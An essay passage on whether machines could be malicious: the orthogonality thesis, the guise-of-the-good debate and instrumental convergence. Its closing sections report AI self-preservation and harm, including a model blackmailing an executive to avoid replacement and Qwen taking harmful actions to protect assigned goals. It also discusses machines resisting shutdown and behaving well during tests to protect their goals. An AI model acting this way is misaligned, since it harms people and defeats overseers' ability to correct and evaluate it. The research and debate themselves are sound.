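Psychologists use a similar test on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers take away the value of a reward, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. The same distinction complicates the test for A and B. A machine that learned to frustrate people because it was paid to do so might continue for a while after the payments stopped, because its training had made the behaviour automatic. Persistence would therefore be weak evidence of malice unless the machine also found new ways to frustrate people when the old ones failed.

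Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, makes the two agents even harder to tell apart in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) by imagining a payment that comes in the far future, perhaps in another universe. A would then never see the money arrive or stop, so its belief in the payment would play almost the same role as B's final goal. Taylor also makes the point mathematically. If an agent doubles the weight it gives to some set of possible worlds, rescales its probabilities so they add up to one, and halves the value of every outcome in those worlds, the changes cancel out, apart from a constant factor that applies to every option, and the agent makes the same choices. An observer therefore can't always tell from an agent's behaviour whether it values harm or believes that harm will pay.

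Taylor "basically" accepts the payment argument, but she doesn't think A and B have to stay alike. If A became more intelligent, it would revise its beliefs about who pays for what, and it might conclude that nobody in another universe would pay it, whereas B has no such belief to revise.

B is spiteful rather than malicious. If the sponsor paid A to cause suffering instead of to frustrate preferences, A's unpaid counterpart would be malicious, and the rest of the argument would be the same.

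### Does the argument need a removable goal?

The phrase "hooked right into the action system" suggests that we could replace A's love of money with something else. Several critics doubt that minds have such replaceable parts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis assumes intelligence and values are absolutely separate, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

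Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a design with separable parts. A world model predicts the results of each plan, a reward function scores those results, and a planner picks the plan with the best score. An engineer could replace the reward function without changing the rest. But many AI systems learn directly which actions lead to reward, without a separate planner or world model, and what they learn for one reward function may be useless for another. Engineers accept this limitation because full planning at every step takes far more computation.

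Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), arguing that a goal is a way of describing behaviour, not a component that produces it. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough proposals, they expect the program to pick something like endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than a scheme to prevent lawsuits. By the same reasoning, a system that scored plans for human misery might pick one that gets a mistakenly high score and hurts nobody.

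This is a good reason not to assume that swapping one part would turn a helpful machine into a malicious one. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a malicious machine is possible, because that claim doesn't require anyone to convert an existing machine. Millidge distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from being able to switch an AI's goal while it runs, and says he is discussing only the second. Someone could train B from the beginning to frustrate people, and its knowledge would then be organised around that goal. Millidge thinks that specialising in one or a few things takes relatively few resources, so B might benefit from having a goal that nobody could remove.

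Recent work also suggests that intelligence doesn't require separate modules. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts future reward without an explicit model of its environment. The paper proves that under certain conditions AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. Like AIXI, it can learn from rewards for almost anything. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more practical example, a neural network with no built-in planner. The network seemed to have learned to search for plans anyway, working forwards and backwards at once, and its plans improved when it had more time to compute. So a machine can apparently learn to plan without an identifiable planning module.

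The strong form of the thesis is more vulnerable to the objection. A con man might read people well because he enjoys their company. Replacing his greed and enjoyment with a wish to disappoint people might ruin the skill that made him worth paying. Another mind might acquire the same skill in some other way, but the payment argument doesn't show that this is always possible without extra difficulty.

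To avoid this problem, Armstrong suggests combining the employer and the employee in one AI. A simple subroutine measures progress toward the goal and rewards the rest of the machine accordingly. If A were the employee, it would still want its reward, but the whole machine would go on frustrating people without an outside employer. The subroutine is vulnerable, however, because A would still have good reason to forge the subroutine's records. Armstrong thinks that an employee even slightly like a human would soon come to share the employer's goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, making the subroutine unnecessary.

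### The cost of caring what others want

B has to know what people want, and they may not tell it. One objection in the discussion around *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* is that an overly simple model of the world can't represent some goals, but this only rules out agents much simpler than B.

A needs the same knowledge to earn its fee, and so does an agent that wants to help. If people have N preferences and a plan would satisfy S of them, it would frustrate N − S, so any model that predicts one number also predicts the other. Helping and harming can still differ in difficulty. People tell their friends what they want and hide it from their enemies, which makes B's job harder, but ruining a wedding takes much less work than arranging one. The strong form of the thesis allows for both differences because they are part of the difficulty of the task, and A faces them too.

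A goal that depends on other people's wishes requires someone to have a wish of their own. Suppose two agents each want only to frustrate the other. If the first wanted rain, the second would want it to stay dry, but neither has any reason to care about the weather, so neither has anything to oppose. Humans have plenty of wishes that don't depend on B, so B doesn't have this problem.

A more serious problem could arise as the agent learns more. Taylor argues that intelligent agents keep revising their account of what exists, and that goals stated in the old terms may not translate well into the new ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but calls the work of translating between basic physics and "paperclip" a tax on the agent. "Preference" is probably harder to translate than "paperclip". A smoker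 may want a cigarette, want to quit and want not to want either. If B hides the cigarettes, it frustrates her desire to smoke but helps her quit. B has nobody to ask which result counts, whereas A could ask its sponsor which one earns the £10.

This gives B a difficulty that A lacks, which the strong form denies. But an agent that wanted everyone's preferences satisfied would face the same difficulty, so that is hardly a reason to expect kindness instead. Taylor also says that values are simpler to specify when they reuse something already in the agent's architecture. A machine that routinely works out what people want already has most of what it would need to frustrate them.

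### Does B hate anyone?

Hatred usually involves a judgement about its target, and B doesn't need to make one. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser taking a person apart never considers what human life is worth, so it isn't disagreeing with us about that. B can likewise consider only how many preferences each plan would frustrate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a superintelligence devoted to titanium cubes could ace an ethics exam. B could too, and might use its knowledge of ethics to learn what upsets people.

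Offering money for the hatred itself doesn't turn planning into hatred. Suppose someone offers a woman a million pounds to hate her neighbour. She can plan to insult him and scratch his car, but she can't decide that he is contemptible just because it would pay. The best she can do is spend a few months with people who despise him and hope to start despising him too. A mind that hated nobody could do all of that planning, so connecting the planning to the woman's actions would produce an agent that wants to hate, which isn't the same as an agent that hates.

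Armstrong's argument from human motives is stronger. A digital copy of a hateful person would presumably keep that person's judgement as well as the wish to do harm, so if such copies are possible and have minds like ours, a machine can hate. But the copy would also remember whatever had made the person hateful. An engineer could try deleting those memories to see whether the hatred survived. It might survive, since people sometimes stay angry long after forgetting what a quarrel was about.

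## Does hatred make sense without a reason?

We would understand a woman who said she still hated an old friend but had forgotten why. But if she said she had never had anything against him, we would probably doubt that "hatred" was the right word. The guise of the good, a much-disputed doctrine about desire, helps to explain that reaction. It holds that whatever people want, they want because something about it seems good to them.

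The doctrine is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*. In Schmid's account of the dialogue in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, Socrates argues that people who do bad things believe them to be good, because bad things make people miserable and nobody wants to be miserable. Kant called it "an old formula of the schools", a phrase Oderberg (2015) quotes in *All for the Good* before defending the doctrine himself. It doesn't require people to want what is best. A smoker who lights another cigarette may know she would be better off without it, but she sees some good in satisfying the craving.

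Most cruelty fits the guise of the good. A torturer may think that his victim deserves to suffer, or he may enjoy having power over someone. The hard case is an agent that wants people to suffer and sees nothing good in it, not even its own pleasure. If the doctrine is true, no agent can want that. Malice could still be a final goal, but something would have to look to the agent like a reason for it.

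### The saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe revived the doctrine in her book *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, though not for anything in particular. We can keep asking him "What's the good of it?" until he gives what she called a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is attractive about having the mud. He might say that it smells like the river he grew up beside. Anscombe thought that if he has no such answer and just insists that he wants it, he deprives the word "want" of its sense.

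He may be wrong about the mud, but *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes a further condition from her book, that the good he sees in it "must really be one of the many forms of good". For example, he could want the mud because he mistakenly believes it will cure his eczema, since health is a real good.

Suppose a man says he wants his neighbour to suffer. If he explains that the neighbour cheated him, or that it would be funny, he passes the test, because justice and amusement are goods even if he is wrong to look for them here. He fails if he says the neighbour has done nothing wrong and he would get no pleasure from the suffering. Saying that the suffering itself seems good would not help him either, unless another person's suffering can be a form of good.

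James Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, replies that Anscombe has confused not knowing what someone wants with not knowing why he wants it. A diner who says "I want a fish" means that he wants to eat one, while an angler on a river bank means that he wants to catch one. We can tell because we know what people usually want in those places. People don't usually want mud, so "I want a saucer of mud" leaves us unsure what the speaker is asking for. But if he asks someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, and he seems weird only because we can't see why he wants it.

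A wish for everyone to suffer as much as possible is clear in the same way. It may be horrible and baffling, but it describes a way the world could be, and we understand it well enough to fear someone who has it.

Lenman also suspects that Anscombe has the explanation backwards. In her view, a want makes sense because its object has some desirable feature. He thinks a feature may count as desirable only because people regularly want things that have it. If so, revenge may make sense to us partly because so many people have wanted it, and a species that had always enjoyed the misery of strangers might find unprovoked cruelty just as easy to understand. Our bafflement at a malicious machine would then reflect what humans tend to want, and would be little evidence about whether such a machine could exist.

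### Evil for its own sake

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan cries "Evil be thou my Good" after God defeats him. Anscombe thought that even this, apparently a clear case of wanting something because it is bad, might pass her test. If someone asked Satan what was good about evil's being bad, he could condemn goodness as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious". He values the freedom of a will that submits to nobody, and he keeps that freedom by doing evil.

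Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, calls a Satan who rejects goodness only because he wants liberty and glory "a rather sappy Satan", since he still loves good things and has merely chosen an odd way to get them. Velleman thinks the real Satan wants what he correctly believes to be unworthy of approval, and would be "just another well-intentioned fool" once he started to think of it as good.

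Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?*, sides with Anscombe and repeats a good objection from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring activities, though all of these are bad. If badness itself attracted him, they should attract him at least a little. It seems more likely that he wants the kind of badness that defies God, and wants it because it defies God.

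Tenenbaum's objection works against an agent that wants badness as such, but malice is a narrower aim. A malicious agent wants people to come to harm, and it need not care whether harm is bad or even have an opinion about it. Like Satan, it would be interested in badly played music only as a way to upset listeners. So an agent might still want others to suffer for its own sake, even if nobody can want evil because it is evil.

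Kant's claim about evil is also limited to human beings. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he denied that they can be "diabolical", meaning that they cannot make opposition to the moral law their motive for acting. He thought people do wrong by putting their own interests ahead of morality. An embezzler, for example, wants the money and would be just as pleased to have come by it honestly. Kant also held that human beings always feel the pull of morality, even when they ignore it. A machine that felt no such pull wouldn't be diabolical in Kant's sense, because it would have nothing to rebel against, but it could still be built to hurt people.

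Augustine's *Confessions* contains a more ordinary example than Satan. One night in his sixteenth year, Augustine and his friends robbed a neighbour's pear tree. The pears were not tempting, he had better ones at home, and the boys barely tasted a few before giving the rest to pigs. When he later asks himself what he enjoyed about the theft, he can "find no item", in the translation Schmid uses, so he seems to have stolen for the sake of stealing.

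But Augustine also found it hard to believe that anyone commits a crime without a motive. He observed that a murderer wants his victim's wife or property, fears him, or wants revenge. So he looked for his own motives and found two. One was pride, since breaking a rule and getting away with it let him feel a little like God. The other was company, because he would never have stolen alone and was ashamed to seem less shameless than his friends. Thomas Aquinas concluded that the theft was only a means to goods such as these.

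The two motives don't fit together well. A boy who wants to show that he answers to nobody shouldn't care so much about what his gang thinks. Scott MacDonald argues that neither motive would have been enough for Augustine without the other. Schmid thinks this underestimates how opposed the motives are. He suggests treating the theft as something the boys did together, and he believes that on this reading it still looks somewhat like doing wrong for its own sake.

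The guise of the good is also hard to refute with examples like the theft of the pears, because a defender can nearly always suggest some good that the thief may have had in mind, and nobody can check. Oderberg expects such disputes to end in stalemate, so he defends the doctrine from a general theory in which the good of a living thing is the fulfilment of its natural appetites. In this sense, plants have an appetite for growth, and people have appetites for knowledge and friendship. It is unclear what this would imply for a machine. If machines have no natural appetites, the theory doesn't apply to them, but if a machine's appetites are whatever its makers gave it, then a machine made to cause suffering would fulfil its nature by doing so.

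Augustine's theft of the pears is a weak example of malice. He says almost nothing about the man who owned the tree, and gives no sign that the boys wanted to upset him.

### Desire and judgement

In his main argument, which doesn't depend on how we read Milton, Velleman compares desire with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining treats "it is raining" as true, and someone who wants rain treats it as something to be made true. This comparison doesn't establish that wanting rain involves judging that rain would be good, in the way that believing it is raining involves judging that the rain is real.

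However, judging something involves more than treating it as true. A man daydreaming about winning a race treats his victory as true, but he hasn't judged that he won. According to Velleman, belief is a judgement because our minds regulate it with the aim of believing what is true, so we normally drop a belief when the evidence turns against it. Desire would be a judgement of value only if we regulated it with the aim of wanting what really deserves to come about.

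Velleman sees no reason to think that we do. Desire seems to aim only at what is attainable. We can wish that the past had been different, but we can't want it to have been, in Velleman's sense of "want", because the past is out of reach. Nothing similar prevents people from wanting what they think is bad. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is obviously false, but a person in a self-destructive mood can want something precisely because it will harm him. Velleman credits this observation to Michael Stocker, whose paper "Desiring the Bad" (1979) argued that people often want things they regard as worthless or worse. Velleman adds that small children want things long before anyone teaches them the idea that some things are worth wanting.

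This is a strong argument against the view that every desire includes a favourable judgement. It suggests that an agent could want people to suffer without judging their suffering to be good, fitting or anything else. Velleman allows that a desire can move someone to act even if they have no reason in mind.

Velleman's own example still involves acting for a reason. He imagines being so bitterly disappointed that he stays indoors and smashes the crockery. He does it because it is worthless, and worthless acts make sense to someone in despair. He isn't trying to feel better, which would strike him as absurd. The philosopher Alex Gregory distinguishes the view that we only want to do what we believe is good from the view that we only want to do what we believe we have reason to do. He suggests that Velleman rejects the first but seems to accept something like the second.

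Velleman designed his example of the despairing man to break the link between reasons and goodness, but even this man has suffered a kind of injury. As Fremstedal points out, nobody can be disappointed without having lost something that seemed valuable. A cruel man who had suffered such a loss would be easier to understand than one who had never lost anything.

### Hume's finger and Parfit's Tuesdays

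Hume went further than Velleman. He wrote in the *Treatise* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He argued that passions don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false, and only what is false can be contrary to reason. Reasoning can still correct a passion indirectly, by showing that it rests on a mistaken belief or that the chosen means won't work. On this view, reasoning could have corrected Othello's hatred, because he wrongly believed that Desdemona was unfaithful, but it could not correct the hatred of a man who wanted everyone to suffer and had all his facts right.

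Parfit disagreed with Hume and offered as a counterexample a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man has made no factual mistake. He knows that agony on a Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it in the normal way. Parfit calls the man's indifference "a bare fact" and thinks it irrational, because the name of the day is no reason to care less about the pain.

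We can adapt the case to malice. Imagine a man who wants everyone born on a Tuesday to suffer. They have done nothing to him, he doesn't believe the day affects their character, and he wouldn't enjoy watching. If Parfit is right about the original preference, this one is surely irrational too. But the man might still be very good at searching birth records and working out the day of the week from a date, so his lack of a reason would not protect the roughly 10,000 targets he would have in a town of 70,000 people.

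For the same reason, Bostrom thinks Parfit's example does not count against the orthogonality thesis. He makes a similar point about moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand such facts. Critics can reply that a mind able to understand everything else would probably understand morality too, but they would need a separate argument for that.

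### What hatred adds

Does the man hate people born on Tuesdays? He has a definite target and his aim may last for life, which is more than malice requires. But he holds nothing against these people and, if asked, would have to say that nothing was wrong with them.

Aristotle contrasts hatred with anger in the *Rhetoric*. Anger comes from an offence against oneself, but people can hate someone merely for being a certain sort of person, and they can hate whole classes, such as thieves and informers. Time cures anger but not hatred, and only anger is painful to feel. An angry person wants the offender to suffer and to know it, whereas someone who hates wants the other person not to exist.

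If Aristotle is right, hatred does not require a personal grievance, or perhaps even much feeling, which makes it easier to imagine in a machine. AM has a grievance and wants to keep its victims conscious, so its attitude would be closer to anger. Other philosophers, including Spinoza, treat feeling as central to hatred. Spinoza defined hatred as a kind of sadness and thought that understanding could weaken it.

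Even someone who hates without a grievance must have some view of their target. People who hate informers think that informers are treacherous. The woman who has forgotten the quarrel presumably still thinks that her old friend is a bad man, even if she can no longer say what he did. She may have lost the evidence for her hatred, but she still has what she takes to be a reason for it. Hatred therefore fits the guise of the good more easily than bare malice does, since anyone who thinks that a person is vile can answer Anscombe's question by saying that he deserves whatever happens to him.

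Hatred can also persist even when its original cause could be put right. In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard described a condition he called demonic despair. As Fremstedal explains it, a person suffers a particular loss and comes to see it as having ruined his whole life. He then refuses all help and takes pride in being a victim, until he hates existence itself. By then, offering to repair the original loss would not help. Persistence alone therefore can't show that a hatred never had a reason.

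### Would a harm-maximiser hate anyone?

Consider a machine whose only final goal is to cause as much human suffering as possible. It has no grievance and no opinion of us, and it may have no feelings.

There is a fair case for calling this hatred. The machine's hostility has a target and never lapses. No offer would make it stop, except the means to cause more suffering elsewhere. We usually judge whether someone hates us by how he treats us over time, and the machine would treat us worse than any human enemy has. Its victims would find it strange to hear that it bore them no ill will. Its lack of feeling doesn't settle the question if Aristotle was right that hatred involves no pain for the hater.

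One argument against calling this hatred is that the machine might also do things that don't fit hatred. Because it wants as much human suffering as possible, it would rather keep a million people in misery than a thousand in the same misery, so it would have a reason to breed more people. People who hate a group rarely want there to be more of its members. Someone who hated us also wouldn't accept a substitute, but if we changed the machine's goal slightly, from human suffering to suffering of any kind, it would abandon us as soon as it found an animal it could make suffer with fewer resources.

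A designer could fix some of this, for example by writing the goal so that only people now alive counted. The machine would then have a set list of victims, and harming anyone else would not satisfy the goal. But it still wouldn't think that anyone on the list was contemptible or deserved to be there. If someone used a random number generator to pick a list of people, we would not say that he hated them, even if he was ready to hurt them all.

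Two examples in Lenman's paper make the machine look even less like someone who hates. One comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man with an urge to turn on radios. The man doesn't want to listen to them or care whether they are tuned to a station. Quinn thought that this urge leaves out the man's evaluation of what he is doing. Lenman replies that evaluation can arise from desires, but only when someone has many of them in a stable pattern, like a person who wants pleasure, fears regretting a joyless life and wants other people to like him. Lenman's other example is a creature that only ever wants to go on eating plankton, and he doubts that it would ever form the concept of a reason.

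The harm-maximiser is like the plankton-eater, except that it is intelligent and seeks our misery instead of plankton. It could learn the concept of a reason, because it would need to predict people who use it. But it would have no use for the concept in its own case, and no other desires that could lead it to think badly of us. It seems better to call the machine malicious and to keep "hatred" for agents that have something against their targets. This is partly a choice about words, but the difference could matter in practice. An agent that thinks we are vile might change its mind if it learned that it was wrong about us, whereas the harm-maximiser has no such belief to correct.

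### What the arguments would rule out

If Anscombe is right, the harm-maximiser doesn't want us to suffer in the full sense of "want", because it can't say what is good about our suffering. That would refute the claim that malice, as a kind of wanting, can exist without any apparent reason. To refute the orthogonality thesis, she would also have to show that a machine must see some good in its aim before it can search for plans and carry them out. Her test concerns what we can make sense of when people tell us what they want. Bostrom already allows for powerful systems with nothing like human desires, and such a system could pursue an aim that nobody could make sense of.

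If Kant is right that no human being has ever willed evil because it was evil, Armstrong's argument from copying human brains is weaker, because there is no brain with that goal to copy. Engineers might still give a machine the goal in another way, or copy someone who simply wanted others to suffer.

Parfit's argument would defeat the claim that any final goal is as rational as any other, but Bostrom never makes that claim. Velleman and Hume only remove objections to the idea of a malicious machine, so each could be right even if nobody could build one. The argument from judgement seems the most convincing of these, but it rules out very little. It implies that a machine with no view of us can't hate us, though such a machine could still do everything to us that a hateful one would.

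## Does hostility need a motive that machines lack?

Some well-known sceptics about AI risk accept that a hostile machine is possible but see no reason to expect one. They argue that people are aggressive because aggression helped their ancestors survive and breed. A machine has no such ancestors, so it would be hostile only if somebody made it that way.

### The argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. They compare it with horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have offspring, and Zador and LeCun think this is why people confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. Natural selection also gave animals a survival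 instinct, but AI systems never went through that process, so they didn't need to develop the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though the males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They offer only a few observations, but even one intelligent animal that doesn't care about rank would show that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate.

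The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He compares the fear of conquering robots to a fear that jet planes, because they outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. In an earlier essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accused people who predict AI disasters of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He traced even serial killers to natural selection acting on one species of primate.

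These writers mostly discuss domination, but their argument applies at least as well to malice. An animal that wants to dominate its rivals may be satisfied once they back down. Wanting them to suffer too is more specific. People may have evolved this desire because spite was sometimes useful, but a machine that has never had rivals seems unlikely to acquire it by chance.

### An argument that relies on the thesis

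Pinker writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", which nearly restates the orthogonality thesis. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one reader wonders whether Pinker has read about the thesis. Pinker's argument depends on it either way, because if high intelligence brought certain goals with it, he would have to show that conquest was not one of them.

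Bostrom and the sceptics both deny that a machine would want power or revenge simply because it was clever. Bostrom uses this point to warn against assuming that a clever machine will be kind, while Pinker uses it to reassure people who fear that one must be cruel.

The thesis supports the warning and the reassurance equally. If a machine could "just as easily" be a shmoo as a conqueror, its intelligence is no reason to expect either. The sceptics' confidence therefore has to come from something else, mainly their trust in designers. Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon, but they think the robots will remain under human command even then.

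In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" to counter what he sees as its goal of getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan for "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Engineers would build a system that could act only to achieve the goals people give it, within guardrails such as subservience to humans and empathy. He also wants many simpler rules, such as one that a robot holding a kitchen knife shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby. He says these built-in goals would do for machines what instincts do for animals.

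LeCun's kitchen robot could stab somebody without wanting to dominate anyone. His plan is consistent with the 2019 argument that machines lack aggressive instincts, but in it he also concedes that this doesn't make them safe, because they also lack protective instincts, which people have to supply.

### Goals without evolved drives

"Hostility needs a motive" can mean that every hostile act has a goal behind it, or that every hostile goal comes from an evolved drive. The sceptics' argument sounds strongest when readers don't separate these claims.

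The claim that a hostile act needs a motive is hard to dispute. A falling rock may kill a climber, but nobody thinks the rock is hostile, because it wasn't trying to do anything. However, almost any goal can lead to an attack. A chess player might poison an opponent to win a tournament, and a machine built to win tournaments could have the same reason to do it, without any drive beyond the goal its makers gave it.

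The claim about drives would make machines much safer if it were true, but the sceptics' own views count against it. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. A thermostat has a purpose in this sense, and it didn't evolve. The definition also allows a goal state in which people suffer. Pinker grants that someone could imagine a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" and advises against building one, advice that would be unnecessary if only evolution could produce a hostile goal.

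The sceptics could make the weaker claim that a machine is unlikely to want people to suffer unless evolution or a cruel designer has given it that goal. This is plausible, but it depends on how training shapes goals, and some of today's systems learn from text written by people, who have evolved drives. Even if malice is unlikely, a machine with some other goal could still attack people because they were in its way.

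### Harm from indifference

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that some things are useful for achieving a very wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals will tend to want them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes the usual examples. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been destroyed. It has a reason to acquire resources and information, because most projects go better with more of them. It also has a reason to protect its final goal from change. If someone altered a paperclip maximiser to want as few paperclips as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer paperclips, so the alteration would be a disaster by the maximiser's present standards.

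None of this requires an instinct. Zador and LeCun are right that a coffee robot would have no evolved fear of death, but it could still resist being switched off if it worked out that the coffee would otherwise not arrive. A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar argument by LeCun, notes that people have no instinct to poison the ants in their homes and mostly don't enjoy it, but do it effectively. The commenter also thinks most people seek money and power as means to other ends, such as doing well at work or impressing the neighbours.

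Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. If instrumental convergence holds, such a machine would harm people when doing so was useful and otherwise ignore them.

Pinker's example of a machine that controls the water level behind a dam can show how this differs from malice. Suppose that the machine ranks plans by the earlier formula, P + wH, with P now standing for its control of the water and H, as before, for people's welfare. It has three plans:

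| Plan | P | H |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release the water slowly | 100 | 0 |
| Open the gates at once and flood a town | 101 | −1,000 |
| Wait until the town is asleep, then open the gates | 99 | −5,000 |

An indifferent machine, with w at zero, floods the town at once because that scores one point more than releasing the water slowly. A slightly benevolent machine, with w at 0.01, scores the slow release at 100, the immediate flood at 91 and a flood while the town is asleep at 49, so it releases the water slowly. A slightly malicious machine, with w at −0.01, scores the same plans at 100, 111 and 149, so it floods the town while people are asleep, even though this makes it worse at controlling the water. The indifferent machine would never choose that plan. Engineers could stop the indifferent machine from flooding anyone by making the slow release two points better, but the same change wouldn't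 stop the malicious one.

Pinker calls scenarios in which an indifferent machine does harm "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to misunderstand a simple instruction. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and finding the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He also expects engineers to test a machine before letting it run anything important.

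Pinker's appeal to understanding conflicts with his own distinction between thinking and wanting. A machine could know that the dam's operators didn't want a flood and still give that fact no weight. It would use its intelligence to balance the water level against the safety of the town only if it had both as goals. Pinker's point about testing is better, because tests could reveal that a machine lacked one of those goals. But a capable machine that wanted to protect its goal would have a reason to behave well during the tests.

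### Would most agents want power?

Tarsney groups self-preservation, resources and information as forms of power. Other philosophers had recently questioned whether agents would seek power by default. Gallow accepted that some instrumental goals are convergent but didn't count power among them, and Thorstad argued that existing mathematical results didn't support serious worries about catastrophe. Tarsney replies with a more general model. Many earlier results applied only to agents that maximise total reward over time, or to worlds with very particular rules.

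In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent always follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's final goals, he draws its utility function at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other.

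A small example shows why such an agent would tend to keep its options open. Suppose there are three outcomes. If the agent goes left, it can later choose between two of them, and if it goes right, it gets the third. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so, leaving ties aside, the agent goes left two times in three. Tarsney offers several definitions of power and argues that power is a convergent instrumental goal under each of them, to different degrees. He concludes that the popular claim has "at least an element of truth".

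He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Given a choice between a guaranteed £1 million and a one-in-ten chance of £1 billion, an agent that wants to restore a village library should take the million, while one that wants to build a city should probably gamble. We can't say which option gives an agent more useful power until we know what it wants, so convergence doesn't help us predict its choice. The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because an option that let it bring about any outcome it liked would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goals.

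Tarsney assumes that his agents always maximise expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption, and real machines may not satisfy it. The argument for catastrophe also assumes that engineers will struggle to remove unwanted tendencies before they release a machine, and he isn't sure of this.

The model also gives no support to the idea that machines would hate us by default. Because the random utility function favours no outcome, an agent is exactly as likely to prefer human misery to human happiness as the reverse. These equal odds reflect our ignorance of what machines will want and aren't a forecast that half of them will be cruel. But the model does imply that a tendency to seek power is poor evidence of malice, since kind and indifferent agents would also have reasons to seek power.

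### Harm to protect an assigned goal

In tests, language models have sometimes done harm when this would protect a goal they had been given. In one experiment, a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) examines the choice behind such behaviour in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It combines 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model must either do the harm or lose the goal. The stakes range from short delays to 100 deaths.

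They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. They used many such comparisons to give each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score S. They then presented the conflicts, had the model answer with a single label, and measured how much probability it gave to each answer. Their main formula for the log-odds of choosing harm was a + bG − cS, where a, b and c are constants fitted to the answers. The formula explained about 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts they had left out of the fitting. Importance alone explained 23 per cent and severity alone 30 per cent.

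The minus sign means that Qwen became less willing to do harm as the harm got worse. A malicious agent would have become more willing, and an indifferent one wouldn't have responded to severity. Qwen behaved more like an agent that gives people's welfare some weight but will sacrifice it for an important enough goal. But its training may simply have taught it to refuse more often when a request mentions something terrible.

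Other results make it doubtful that the model had any settled motive. Jaipersaud and Creager sometimes inserted an answer into the transcript as though the model had given it, then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3 per cent of the time after an inserted refusal. These rates varied little between conflicts.

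Jaipersaud and Creager also wrote up 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios, which generally moved the model towards refusal. The model chose harm in 48 per cent of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, but in 74 per cent when it had to act by calling a software tool. By Armstrong's informal test, this counts against a settled goal, since a wish to protect the assigned goal, or to hurt anyone, should not depend so heavily on the format of an answer.

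The researchers then placed the same 94 conflicts in a simulated email inbox, with 1,880 runs in each of three versions. The model did the harm in 45 per cent of runs when the prompt stated that only the harmful action would save the goal. The rate fell to 25 per cent when the model had to infer this from open messages, and to 3 per cent when it had to find the messages too. In 84 per cent of the runs in that last version, the model neither did the harm nor refused, so the low rate is not good evidence of restraint. In the rest, it did the harm about 17 or 18 per cent of the time. A more capable model might find the relevant messages more often, and this experiment can't show what it would do then.

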